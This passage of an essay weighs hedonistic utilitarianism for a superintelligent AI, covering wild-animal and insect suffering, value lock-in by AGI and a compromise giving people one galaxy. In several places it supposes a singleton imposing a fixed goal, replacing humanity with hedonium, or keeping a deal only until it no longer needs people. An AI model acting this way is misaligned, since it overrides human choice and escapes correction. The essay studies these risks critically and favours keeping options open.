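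Successors are a harder problem, because the machine will want them to differ from itself. Omohundro thinks it will deliberate very carefully before modifying itself, since a subtle change to its goal could make it behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its future. But care may not be enough if the new design is much cleverer and thinks in concepts the old one can't follow. Every big improvement in the machine's understanding of minds could also bring a new ontological crisis, which copies many light years apart might resolve differently.

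The machine could forbid distant copies from redesigning themselves, or stay in one place and send out only simple machines. Either would help protect its goal from change but would probably produce less pleasure, so it would have to weigh the two. A pleasure maximiser would probably keep its goal for a very long time, but the goal's meaning might slowly change.

### Would any superintelligence come to value pleasure?

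Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If so, a superintelligence will value pleasure only if its makers give it that goal, on purpose or by accident. Pearce isn't convinced. In an online discussion, he argued that all beings that feel find bliss more valuable than agony. He suggested that once they could rewrite their own genes and control their own reward circuits, they might all eventually choose lives that vary between degrees of great happiness.

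Pearce offered this only as a possibility we don't know enough to rule out. He accepted that the orthogonality thesis might be plausible for an AI that rapidly improved itself. His argument is strongest for creatures like us, who already know what agony is like. A machine that felt nothing could learn every fact about human brains without finding anything to enjoy. A machine that did feel might want only its own bliss, which would make it an egoist rather than a utilitarian.

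A machine might instead come to value everyone's pleasure because it discovered that it ought to. According to Häggström, this would require that an objectively true morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and that knowing it compels the agent to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Hedonistic utilitarianism would also have to be the true morality. If each of these four claims independently had an even chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 6 per cent.

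The claim that moral knowledge compels action may be the hardest to accept. Häggström imagines telling a machine whose only goal is to win at Go that killing everyone would reduce the world's pleasure. The machine could agree and reply that it cares about Go. If it considered adopting a better goal, it would judge "better" by how many games it expected to win. Häggström admits that this reasoning is slightly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal, which is partly what is in dispute. He also mentions AI researcher Stuart Armstrong's suggestion that superintelligences might tend to settle on one of several goals, depending on the goal they started with.

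The idea that intelligence leads to moral truth should worry hedonists as much as it encourages them. If the idea is correct but hedonism is false, a machine built to maximise pleasure would eventually give up that goal. Value pluralists might hope for this, but relying on it would be risky because the machine might turn the galaxy into hedonium first.

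## Would replacing wild nature reduce suffering?

A machine that kept its goal would have to decide what to do about wild animals long before it reached another galaxy. Tomasik (2009), in *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, points out that wild animals vastly outnumber those on factory farms, in laboratories and in people's homes. *Insect Suffering Is The Biggest Issue In The World*, a post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, puts the number of insects and similar creatures at 10¹⁸, or about 125 million for every person. If these creatures can feel, their pleasure and suffering could easily make up most of V on Earth.

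The superintelligence might clear a forest regardless of how its animals felt, if it had a better use for the sunlight. But whether the clearing itself would reduce suffering on balance or destroy a great deal of happiness depends on whether wild animals' net welfare is negative.

### Most animals die young

In a stable population, each pair of parents leaves on average two offspring that live to breed. Suppose a pair of fish has 1,000 young that hatch, and 2 survive. There are then 998 ÷ 2 = 499 early deaths for each survivor. For the total to break even, each survivor's life must contain 499 times as much good as each early death contains bad. Many species have far more young. *Towards Welfare Biology* (Ng, 1995) reports 6,000 to 20,000 eggs per bullfrog brood and 2 million per scallop spawning.

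Even if 499 animals die young for every one that survives, pleasure could still outweigh suffering, because a death can be much shorter than a life. Suppose each early death involves ten minutes of agony at 100 units a minute, or 1,000 units of suffering. Each survivor then needs 499,000 units of net pleasure to offset those deaths. If it lives for two years and is awake for sixteen hours a day, that averages only 0.7 units per waking minute. But if the young instead starve for three days at 10 units a minute, each death involves 43,200 units, and the survivor needs to average about 31 units per waking minute, roughly three times the intensity of the hunger.

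The ratio also depends on when young animals begin to feel. If 900 of the 1,000 die before they can feel anything, it falls from 499 to 49. Nearly all scallop deaths may come that early, if scallops can feel at all.

Tomasik thinks that suffering probably outweighs happiness in nature because of predators, disease, hunger and the number of early deaths. The philosopher Oscar Horta agrees and wants people to help wild animals where they can. Tomasik also considers the objection that wild animals don't kill themselves. This is weak evidence that their lives are good, since natural selection would favour animals that struggled to stay alive however they felt.

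### Ng's proof and its correction

Ng, an economist, wanted biologists to study animals' welfare as well as their survival. He called this subject "welfare biology" and argued that an animal that dies before it can mate probably has negative welfare. In his example, an adult has ten young and three survive. If each survivor's life is worth 2 units and each early death −1, the brood's total is 6 − 7 = −1. Halving the number of births might leave two survivors out of five, for a total of 4 − 3 = +1.

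The values of 2 and −1 are invented, so the example can't show that nature's total is negative. Ng therefore tried to derive the answer from evolution. Let E be the enjoyment of an animal that succeeds in breeding, S the suffering of one that fails, and n the number of failures for each success. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Animals pursue what feels good and avoid what feels bad, so natural selection favours a large gap between how success and failure feel. That gap is E + S.
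2. Both feelings use up energy, and each extra unit of feeling costs more than the last.
3. Enjoyment and suffering cost about the same to produce, so a body can create the gap more cheaply with some of each than with enjoyment alone.
4. Failures outnumber successes, so total suffering (n × S) exceeds total enjoyment (E).

Ng called this conclusion the "Buddhist Premise", and other writers cited it for over twenty years to support a grim view of nature. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found that the fourth step doesn't follow. If eight animals fail for every one that succeeds, eight spend energy on suffering and only one spends it on enjoyment. Selection therefore favours milder suffering and stronger enjoyment. More animals suffer, but each suffers less, and either effect can outweigh the other.

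The result depends on how quickly feeling grows with the energy spent on it. All three curves below meet the conditions Ng set in 1995, and each row assumes eight failures for every success.

| Strength of feeling grows as | E compared with S | Total for all nine animals |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to the power ¼ | 2 times | 4 times as much suffering as enjoyment |
| Energy to the power ½ | 8 times | Equal |
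| Energy to the power ¾ | 512 times | 64 times as much enjoyment as suffering |

Nobody has measured the real curve. Studies of perception suggest that it might be logarithmic, in which case suffering may or may not predominate, but is more likely to in animals that feel more intensely. A hedonist might therefore worry more about whales than about flies. Groff and Ng are cautious about this, because a larger brain may also need more energy to produce the same feeling.

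Zach Groff stressed in a forum post, *How much do wild animals suffer?*, that the correction doesn't show that enjoyment predominates. The whole model may also be wrong, because it assumes that feelings evolved as rewards and punishments, when they may have evolved partly to help animals concentrate on a threat. Animals also don't have a separate feeling for failing to breed. A starving fish larva probably feels hunger through much the same mechanisms as a hungry adult that will go on to breed, so selection may not be able to make hunger milder for the larva without dulling it in the adult.

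### Good lives in the wild

Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive wild animal welfare*, challenge the pessimists more directly. According to Faunalytics' summary of the paper, *Wild Animals Can Live Positive Lives*, they argue that many predators kill quickly and that shock may numb an injured animal's pain while it tries to escape. They also doubt that prey animals live in constant fear, since an antelope that was always anxious would waste energy it needed for feeding. They add that the antelope has plenty of everyday pleasures.

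This is a good reply to people who base their view of nature on films about predators. It is a weaker reply to the argument from early deaths, because most animals that hatch die before adulthood. Browning and Veit could answer that argument only if larvae feel very little or die very quickly, which may be true but is hard to check.

They don't claim to have shown that wild lives are good. They conclude that until scientists develop ways to measure welfare in the wild, both sides are relying on intuition. Existing research may also be lopsided. Rethink Priorities, a research group, quotes a review which found that animal welfare scientists have concentrated on negative experiences and done very little work on happiness.

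Sebo (2021), in *Wild animal ethics*, also thinks it is far from clear whether wild animals have lives worth living. Many need company and things to do as well as food, and there are millions of species, so he expects learning what they all need would take decades or longer. A superintelligence could work faster. It could follow a thousand young fish from hatching to death, record what happened to each, and find out at what age a painkiller first changed how they behaved. These observations would show how long the deaths last and might suggest when feeling begins, but they wouldn't provide a common scale for hunger and pleasure.

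### Which animals can suffer?

Few scientists doubt that mammals can suffer. Evidence that fish can suffer has also grown, and Otchere (2026), in *Researchers are finding evidence that fish feel pain*, describes support from anatomy and behavioural experiments. Whether insects can suffer is harder to judge, and there are so many of them that the answer could determine whether the total welfare of wild animals is positive or negative.

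Behaviour can mislead us about whether an animal feels. If an egg rolls out of a goose's nest, she will roll it back with her bill. But geese do the same with ping-pong balls and beer bottles, and if someone takes the egg away halfway through, the goose continues the rolling motion without it. Some biologists concluded that this is a mindless program. Ng warned against inferring from such behaviour that an animal can't feel, since people also do many things automatically and we don't doubt that they can feel.

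In 2020 the British government asked the philosopher Jonathan Birch to lead a study of which animals are sentient. The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering* reports that his team developed eight criteria, which led Parliament to recognise octopuses, squid, crabs and lobsters as sentient in a 2022 law. Birch and other researchers then applied the same criteria to insects. The evidence for sentience in flies and cockroaches was about as strong as it was for some of the animals the law already protects.

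Injured fruit flies, for example, become more sensitive to heat. An uninjured fly tries to escape at about 42°C and an injured one at 38°C, according to Asterisk's *The case for insect consciousness*. An influential 1984 review, which Ng cited, claimed that insects lack nociceptors, the cells that detect harmful heat or pressure. Researchers have since found several kinds in insects, as Faunalytics' *It’s Time To Stop Assuming That Insects Don’t Feel Pain* explains.

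But nociceptors can trigger a reflex without any pain. Faunalytics' *Insects, Pain, And Robotics* summarises a more sceptical paper, which points out that engineers can program a robot to behave as if it were in pain, and that insects might gain less than we do from actually feeling pain. The writer Beijer (2026) adds in *On insect death and the crisis of post-literacy* that insects have no cerebral cortex, which plays a large part in mammals' pain. This argument is weaker than the one about robots, because octopuses have no cerebral cortex either and the evidence that they feel pain is very good.

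### "Insects Matter More Than People"

In September 2026, Matthew Adelstein, the utilitarian who favours handing control to reflective AIs, published a post called "Insects Matter More Than People" on his blog, Bentham's Bulldog. He put the chance that insects feel pain at over 50 per cent. The post drew so much scorn that he added a note saying most utilitarians and effective altruists don't share his view.

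If 8 billion people each have 1 unit of net welfare, and 10¹⁸ insects each have a life that is equally good or equally bad by insect standards, total welfare depends almost entirely on how much an insect's feelings count compared with a person's.

| Weight of an insect's feelings | Total if insects' lives are bad | Total if insects' lives are good |
|---|---|---|
| One-thousandth of a person's | −999,992 billion | +1,000,008 billion |
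| One-millionth | −992 billion | +1,008 billion |
| One-billionth | +7 billion | +9 billion |
| Nothing | +8 billion | +8 billion |

Insects collectively outweigh people if each insect counts for more than one 125-millionth as much as a person. Being unsure whether insects feel anything makes little difference. Tomasik's *Do Bugs Feel Pain?* (Utilitarian Essays) recommends multiplying an insect's possible suffering by the probability that it is sentient. If insects' lives are bad, a 50 per cent chance of sentience and a weight of one-millionth still give an expected total welfare of −492 billion.

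In an earlier post, *Insects are not moderately important*, Adelstein argued that nobody can take a moderate view of how much insects matter. He estimated that each dollar given to charities that save human lives prevents about 14,000 years of insect life, because people take up land where insects would live. The dollar therefore does far more good than the donor knew if those lives are bad, and far more harm if they are good. Someone who gives insects a weight of one-billionth can still be moderate, but it is hard to justify that figure over one-millionth.

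The economics blogger Smith (2026), in *The problem(s) with utilitarianism*, thinks the insects expose a flaw in the theory, not a neglected duty. He starts with a case most people like, in which a government takes a billion dollars from Elon Musk, who wouldn't notice, and gives 10,000 working people $100,000 each. The principle is to move resources to wherever they do the most good, and if we keep applying it, we end up asking whether bugs matter more than humans. Smith says people usually apply utilitarianism only where such problems don't arise, and he expects this to become harder as AI advances. A machine built to maximise V couldn't limit the principle to those cases.

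In *Bugs* (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan used insects to attack animal rights in general. Even scrupulous activists kill insects by walking about and living in houses, and they don't condemn one another for it. Caplan infers that they don't really believe killing insects is wrong, and that it probably isn't. This argument is weak, because plenty of people who believe they should give more to the poor don't do so either. Caplan also says that when an argument's conclusion is extremely implausible, we should reject one of its premises, and that we find the most reliable premises by common sense. The philosopher Walter Veit, who wrote the paper on positive welfare with Browning, replies in *Bryan Caplan vs Effective Altruism* (2026) that Caplan is refusing to look at the evidence about bees and shrimps.

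Caplan's method is reasonable when he applies it to the whole argument. If "insects matter more than people" is absurd, at least one step in the argument must be wrong. The error could be the claim that insects feel, the weight given to their feelings, or the rule that tiny amounts of suffering add up without limit. We can't tell which from common sense alone, so the absurdity of Adelstein's conclusion isn't evidence that insects feel no pain.

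More cautious writers face the same problem. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) review recent books by Birch, Sebo and the anthropologist Webb Keane. They find that all three writers endorse principles that seem to require drastically downgrading human interests, but then recommend fairly conservative policies.

### Leave it, redesign it or remove it

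Leaving nature alone would be the machine's best choice only if nature contained more pleasure than suffering and nothing better could use the space, or if interfering would sacrifice more welfare than it gained. Freedom might improve wild animals' lives a little. The philosopher Clare Palmer and a co-author ask how much wild animals benefit from making their own choices, which farmed animals mostly can't do.

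A more active machine could reduce births. If a pair of fish had 10 young instead of 1,000 and two still survived, there would be 4 early deaths for each survivor instead of 499. Ng found that in a standard model of competing species, lower birth rates needn't reduce the number of adults once populations stabilize. People already limit births among wild animals on a small scale. Wild Animal Initiative's *Library* includes a 2024 paper on using contraception to improve wild animals' welfare.

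But if 990 young fish never hatch, the animals that would have eaten them will go hungry, so the machine would have to change the predators too. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested in 2010 that we should hope for predatory species to die out gradually. Pearce would rather redesign them, and the forum entry *Welfare biology* lists his 2016 proposal to use gene drives to reduce suffering throughout the living world. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all of an animal's young inherit it, rather than the usual half or so. It can therefore spread through a wild population even if it doesn't help the animals survive. A machine might make injuries hurt less this way, or perhaps in time make foxes that live on plants. If foxes stopped eating rabbits, it would also have to control the rabbits' births, or they would starve.

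Once the machine manages births, food and pain for every species, little wildness remains. Removing ecosystems might take fewer resources than managing them. Removal would end all the suffering in an ecosystem, along with all the pleasure. A strict negative utilitarian would consider that an improvement even if most of the animals were happy, as long as the removal didn't cause more suffering than it prevented.

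Removing only part of an ecosystem is riskier. Thornton, in *Insect declines threaten more than pollinators*, reports on a 2026 review of the many ways other animals depend on insects, which feed young birds, pollinate plants and recycle nutrients. A machine that removed the insects first would starve the birds. It would also have poor records of insects, because most live in places that nobody monitors, as Crocker (2026) points out in *Ecological dark matter*. Even the effect people have already had on insect numbers is uncertain. In the debate *Ethics and Insecticide*, Adelstein cites estimates that humans have cut them by about 70 per cent, but says the true figure might be nearer 10.

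### Wildness for its own sake

Many environmentalists would object to every option except leaving nature alone. They think a species, a forest or a river system is good in itself, whatever the creatures in it feel. The American ecologist Aldo Leopold wrote in 1949 that an act is right when it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of the living community.

The philosopher Richard Routley supported this kind of view in 1973 by imagining the last man on Earth, who spends his final days destroying every plant and animal he can. Most people think he does wrong, even though no human will be left to miss what he destroys. The animals' suffering explains part of that reaction. We can exclude suffering by supposing that only an ancient forest is left, with nothing in it that can feel. Anyone who still thinks he shouldn't burn it down values something that V leaves out. A hedonist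 will suspect that they are imagining, without realizing it, a visitor who would have enjoyed the trees.

The natural processes that environmentalists value include the early deaths. If a billion young fish really starve in misery to keep a species going, it seems callous to say only that the species is flourishing. Most environmentalists could accept that suffering matters as well as wildness. But once they weigh both on one scale, they face the pluralist's problem with hedonium. If they value a forest at a million units and its insects' suffering comes to a billion, the suffering outweighs the forest's value.

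People who believe in animal rights can oppose the machine without valuing wildness. Birch has proposed an ethic in which insects count morally but have no right against harm that is necessary for health or farming. Pepper's *In Defence of Robust Rights for All Sentient Creatures* (2026) criticises this as too weak. On a view like hers, the machine may not kill a deer merely because it expects the deer's life to go badly. Another commentary on Birch, *Ethics for a tragic world* (2026), objects that his approach rules out large-scale help for animals, and proposes that humanity as a whole has a duty to care for every sentient being. That duty would favour redesigning nature over leaving it alone or removing it.

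### A sum with an unknown sign

Suppose the machine thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that nature's total is −100 and a 40 per cent chance that it is +100. The expected total is −20, so removing nature now would gain 20 units on average. If the machine first found out which was true, it would remove nature only in the bad case, for an average gain of 60. The machine could easily wait through a long period of research, but if the pessimists are right, animals would suffer in the meantime as young fish went on starving.

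Removing the fish is also much harder to reverse than leaving them alone. If the machine leaves them alone and later learns that their lives are bad, it can still act. If it removes them and later learns that their lives were good, it could perhaps rebuild the species from stored DNA, but it couldn't recover the happiness the fish would have had in the meantime.

The machine could make some improvements without knowing whether nature as a whole is good or bad. If a fish that is about to die anyway feels less pain, total welfare rises whether it started at −100 or +100. The machine would have to be careful, though, because an animal that felt no pain at all might injure itself, as Jo Cameron does.

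Groff and Ng recommend research and ordinary conservation for now, since we know much more about how nature benefits people than about how wild animals feel. Ng opposed any large intervention in the near future. He wanted to improve farms first, where giving crowded chickens and pigs 50% more space might spare them enormous suffering for a small rise in the price of meat.

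## What is lost if one goal is fixed for ever?

If a singleton has V as its supergoal and V turns out to be a mistake, nobody will be able to try to correct it, whereas people who regretted removing a species of fish could try to bring it back. The mistake would matter less if the goal faded within a few centuries, as most rulers' plans have.

### How a goal could outlast every ruler

Rulers who wanted to fix their people's values permanently have failed because they died, their heirs disagreed with them, or foreign armies and new inventions disrupted their plans. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in "AGI and Lock-in" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities in every area, could remove these obstacles. The philosopher William MacAskill repeats their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

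A government with no serious rivals might try to keep one constitution in force for ever. It could train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and give it command of the army and police robots. It could store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster destroys them all. As the working AGIs learn and change, the government could reload an original copy to check that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American Constitution means.

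Death would no longer remove a ruler either. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AGI to imitate his personality and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Once people can design new minds, they can also choose what those minds want, so a regime could create citizens who sincerely approve of it and need no surveillance. A pleasure maximiser would have little reason to create minds that wanted to replace V.

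A government could come to hold power for ever without planning to from the start. If it is secure for ten years, it might use that time to become secure for another twenty, and then use those twenty to gain forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment could therefore come well before anyone has the technology to hold power for ever.

The machine might still lose control if its understanding of its goal drifts as it builds successors, or if another civilisation arrives. MacAskill thinks it about as likely as not that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if life on Earth died out. But a star system may be much easier to defend than to conquer, so even a stronger civilisation might not displace the machine. New inventions might also threaten its control, but they will become rarer as a civilisation discovers most of what there is to discover.

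These are arguments about what is technically possible, and nobody has seen an AGI run an institution for even ten years. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he lists lock-in among the weakest parts of that case and calls his own main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". However, a goal needn't last for ever to do permanent damage. If the machine replaced everyone with hedonium, the people would still be gone even if it lost control a thousand years later.

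### One mistake in a wonderful world

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that a rich and peaceful future could still lose most of its value through a single moral mistake. They point out that since farming began, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments, and that often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. We are probably making serious moral mistakes too, so a machine that always acted on today's best moral opinion would keep repeating them.

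They suggest that a future's value may be the product of several factors. For example, five things might matter: happiness, freedom, variety, the treatment of digital minds and the number of people, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 1 on four of them and 0.1 on freedom has an average score of 0.82 but a value of only 0.1. If every score is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, the average future is worth about 0.03, and a future that is better than three-quarters of the others is worth only slightly more.

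This model has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's phone number analogy, because it isn't clear that we should multiply goods instead of adding them. It also can't produce a value below zero, so it can't represent a future full of torment. And the scores probably aren't independent, since a society that treats digital minds well may be more likely to get other things right.

The argument against fixing a theory of wellbeing doesn't depend on multiplication. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a future full of "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no real autonomy and never grow. If an objective list theory is true, this future may have lost almost everything of value. If hedonism is true, it would instead be a mistake to fill the universe with people who study, fall in love and make music, because the same resources could have supported far more bliss. Using the figures invented earlier,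 a universe of digital people with friends and projects would contain only a fifth of the possible pleasure.

The digital people could work out that they had chosen wrongly and change course, but happiness machines without language or memory couldn't. If the machines had replaced everybody, only the singleton would be left to notice the mistake.

### A bet on one theory

Suppose someone is 30 per cent confident in hedonism and 70 per cent in a rival theory. A future that fits the true theory is worth 100, and any other future is worth 0. She can give the singleton one of the two goals now, or she can wait. Waiting loses a tenth of the future's value but gives her a 90 per cent chance of choosing the true theory.

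| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Fix hedonism now | 0.3 × 100 | 30 |
| Fix the rival now | 0.7 × 100 | 70 |
| Wait, then choose | 0.9 × 90 | 81 |

Waiting is best, although it always loses some value and sometimes leads to the wrong choice. Waiting would still be best if it lost 22 per cent of the value, or if further study led to the right theory only 78 per cent of the time.

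The zeros are too low, because most pluralists think bliss is worth something. If the wrong future is worth 20 instead of 0, the three options are worth 44, 76 and about 83. Waiting is still the best option, but by a smaller margin.

A more confident hedonist, who is 95 per cent sure, does better by fixing hedonism now, which is worth 95, than by waiting, which is still worth 81. But a tenth is an enormous amount to lose by waiting, since the thousand-year delay considered earlier lost only a millionth of the total. With a loss that small, even she should wait if study would raise her chance of being right from 95 per cent to 95.0001 per cent. The rest of the tenth would have to come from dangers during the delay, such as a war, or a less scrupulous group building its own singleton first.

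It is also optimistic to expect the right answer nine times in ten. Bostrom thinks even our greatest philosophers can barely do philosophy, and hopes that a superintelligence could make much faster progress in ethics. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, is more doubtful. If there is no objective moral truth, people who agree today may come to disagree as they think further, just as two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Someone could still define "the right theory" as the one she would accept after long reflection, but her neighbour might reflect for just as long and accept a different one.

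Even if careful reflection would lead everyone to the truth, people may not accept it when they hear it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

Hedonism also has more than one version, because even convinced hedonists could disagree about which physical structures feel pleasure and which experiences are best. If the machine's makers have only a one-in-three chance of choosing the right version, fixing hedonism now is worth 10, not 30.

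### Can we compare the stakes?

The most contested assumption in the table is that the best future is worth 100 whichever theory is true. MacAskill and Moorhouse define value by gambles. A future has half the value of the best one if it is exactly as good as a gamble with equal chances of the best future and extinction. This definition works within one theory, but it doesn't establish whether 100 points for a hedonist are worth the same as 100 points for a pluralist.

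If hedonism's best future is worth 1,000 and the rival's is still worth 100, fixing hedonism now is worth 300 and fixing the rival is worth 70. Waiting is worth 0.81 × (0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 100) = 299.7. Fixing hedonism at once is therefore narrowly the best choice, although she thinks hedonism is probably false.

A hedonist has some reason to claim the larger number of galaxies, because on the total view, twice as many galaxies of happy beings are twice as good. Forethought puts the number of galaxies we could ever affect at 20 billion. Many other people would be satisfied with much less. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and very happy people, living on Earth or beyond it, with nature restored and hardly any animal suffering. Someone might reasonably think this is already most of what we could hope for.

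If every theory's best future must count for the same amount, the weight we give a theory in everyday decisions can depend on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. The best future on the total view became over a billion times better, so each happy life became less than a billionth as large a share of it. Under this rule, a person deciding how to help a thousand strangers would have had to give the total view less than a billionth of its previous weight because of this discovery. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this absurd, and it is hard to disagree.

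Counting happy beings one for one has a worse result. If each of Häggström's 10⁴⁵ blissful minds counts as much as one of his 10²⁴ thriving people, even a one in 10²⁰ chance that hedonism is true would justify replacing the people. Hardly anyone can be that sure a moral theory is false, so the theory with the largest numbers would always determine the choice.

Statistical methods for making different scales comparable avoid some of these problems, but they can favour different plans. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a cautious plan, which has a 90 per cent chance of the common-sense utopia, with a risky one, which has a 70 per cent chance of a near-perfect future and a 10 per cent chance of a dystopia. Some methods favour the cautious plan, and another strongly favours the risky one. The figure of 81 is therefore a good argument for waiting only if one thinks the stakes are roughly equal.

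### A galaxy for people

Bostrom's idea of keeping the Milky Way as a preserve and filling everywhere else with hedonium offers a way to avoid choosing one theory. If there are 20 billion galaxies to share, the hedonist gives up only one, and the other side may hardly miss the rest. Shulman and Bostrom guess that ordinary people might find even 0.01 per cent of all resources at least 90 per cent as good as having everything, because a civilisation with digital minds would be so rich.

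Suppose the woman who is 30 per cent confident in hedonism thinks the same about one galaxy. The preserve is worth almost exactly 100 to her if hedonism is true and 90 if the rival view is true, so its expected value is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 90 = 93, which is better than waiting.

The preserve is also better for both sides than a fight. If hedonists and pluralists each have an even chance of winning the whole universe, each side can expect half of what it wants. With the preserve, the hedonists get 99.999999995 per cent of what they want and the pluralists about 90 per cent. The deal works because a tiny share of the universe is nearly enough for the pluralists, which leaves the rest for the hedonists, who want as much as possible.

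Häggström objects to the preserve on the grounds that the other galaxies are irrelevant to what one does with this one. His objection is strongest against somebody who knows that hedonism is true, as the AI in Bostrom's story does. The woman with 30 per cent confidence has a better defence than Bostrom's, because she is insuring against being wrong. But her defence relies on giving both theories equal stakes. If she counts beings one for one, her defence fails too, given Häggström's numbers.

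Häggström later pointed out that we might never get to make the choice. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, and any superintelligence that learns this must act on it, then building one dooms us. Its makers will face what he calls a "momentous dilemma" between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe only if the machine can know the truth without acting on it. He finds Bostrom's compromise "astonishing". In his earlier post he admitted that he doesn't know what he would do himself, and that he might give in to the argument from fractions after all.

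### Who would still refuse

Pluralists who want as much friendship and knowledge as possible would refuse the preserve, because one galaxy would give them a 20-billionth of what they could have. They and the hedonists could instead divide the universe in half, or look for what Forethought calls a "hybrid good", such as a society of people who are both blissful and wise. Digital people with friends and projects are one such hybrid. But a hedonist would get only 20 per cent of what she wants from a universe full of them, and 50 per cent from half a universe of hedonium, so she would rather divide it. She would prefer the hybrid if digital people needed less than twice as much power as minimal minds.

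Superficial agreement doesn't make a bargain easier. If Annie and Bob both think worship matters most but believe in different gods, neither has much to offer the other. Annie might do better to trade with an environmentalist who wants quite different things.

Some environmentalists would object to turning distant galaxies into anything. People who put ending suffering first would worry more about the preserve, where humans and animals might go on having accidents and toothaches for billions of years. They might also distrust the hedonium. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a view on which good things stop adding much value once there are enough of them, but bad things count separately. On their figures, a universe-wide civilisation could then lose more than half of the achievable value if only one part in 10²² of it were bad. Someone with this view might be content with one galaxy and still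 care a great deal about what happens in the others.

People who believe in self-government will ask who had the right to divide up the universe. A bargain between two groups of philosophers wouldn't give everyone else a say, and the people in the preserve might still live under the machine's rule.

Bargaining has its own danger, because one side can make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her what she wants. Even if he gives in, he may wish she had never been there to bargain with. Anyone who weighs suffering heavily has to fear that a few threats, if carried out, could outweigh everything the bargain achieved.

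The parties would also have to make the deal before anyone had complete control, because people have little to offer a singleton that can take whatever it likes. They would then need a way to make it last, because a machine that wanted only to maximise V would agree to the preserve while it needed people's cooperation and take the Milky Way once it didn't. Shulman and Bostrom think keeping such a deal is harder than describing one. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it and would design later generations to want the same. This would be value lock-in too, but it would lock in a compromise between several views rather than a single view.

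### Keeping options open

*How to Make the Future Better*, an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, proposes delaying events that could force civilisation onto a single course. According to the series' contents, the methods include preventing autocracy after AGI, governing the use of space, making commitments explicitly temporary and slowing the intelligence explosion. As an example of a temporary commitment, governments could agree that any claim to another galaxy will lapse after a century.

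A hedonist can object that this wastes an enormous amount of happiness. If the Milky Way could hold 10⁴⁵ blissful minds, losing a millionth of their happiness to delay would equal losing all the happiness of 10³⁹ minds. Häggström's complaint about fractions applies to calling this "only a millionth". The hedonist is right about the size of the loss, but under her theory she must also count what the delay might gain. If she has any doubt about which minds feel pleasure, a slightly better chance of identifying them correctly could be worth far more than 10³⁹ happy lives. To reject all delay, she would have to be almost certain of hedonism, of her definition of pleasure and of the machine.

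Others object that keeping options open is also a choice of values. Hens with broken legs and starving young fish will go on suffering while people deliberate, and a negative utilitarian may not consider that neutral. Somebody also has to stop impatient groups from claiming galaxies or launching their own singletons, which takes a lot of power. The rules for deliberating will favour some conclusions too. A vote among everyone alive, for example, would leave out the trillions of minds who might have existed.

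MacAskill and Moorhouse largely accept this, and write that there is often "no safe option". A society that waits might cling to early twenty-first-century values and miss centuries of moral progress, or its values might drift until they were worthless. It might also become so afraid of moral error that it meddled in everything its members did.

MacAskill adds that refusing to lock in one's values can seem "morally reckless", since a liberal who could make liberal democracy permanent might not want to risk a fascist takeover in two hundred years. But a fascist could use the same argument to justify making fascism permanent. If everybody who finds the argument convincing acts on it, they will fight over who gets to settle the future, and the strongest will win, whether or not they are right.

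So delay isn't neutral, but its mistakes are easier to correct than those of fixing a goal for ever. Hedonists who lose the argument this century can try again in the next, but pluralists would have no second chance once a machine was maximising V. People can also reduce some suffering while they wait. Sotala and Gloor argue that preventing suffering on an astronomical scale is in the common interest of many different value systems. Hedonists, pluralists and negative utilitarians could agree on that, and on treating hens better, long before they agreed on how to use the other galaxies.
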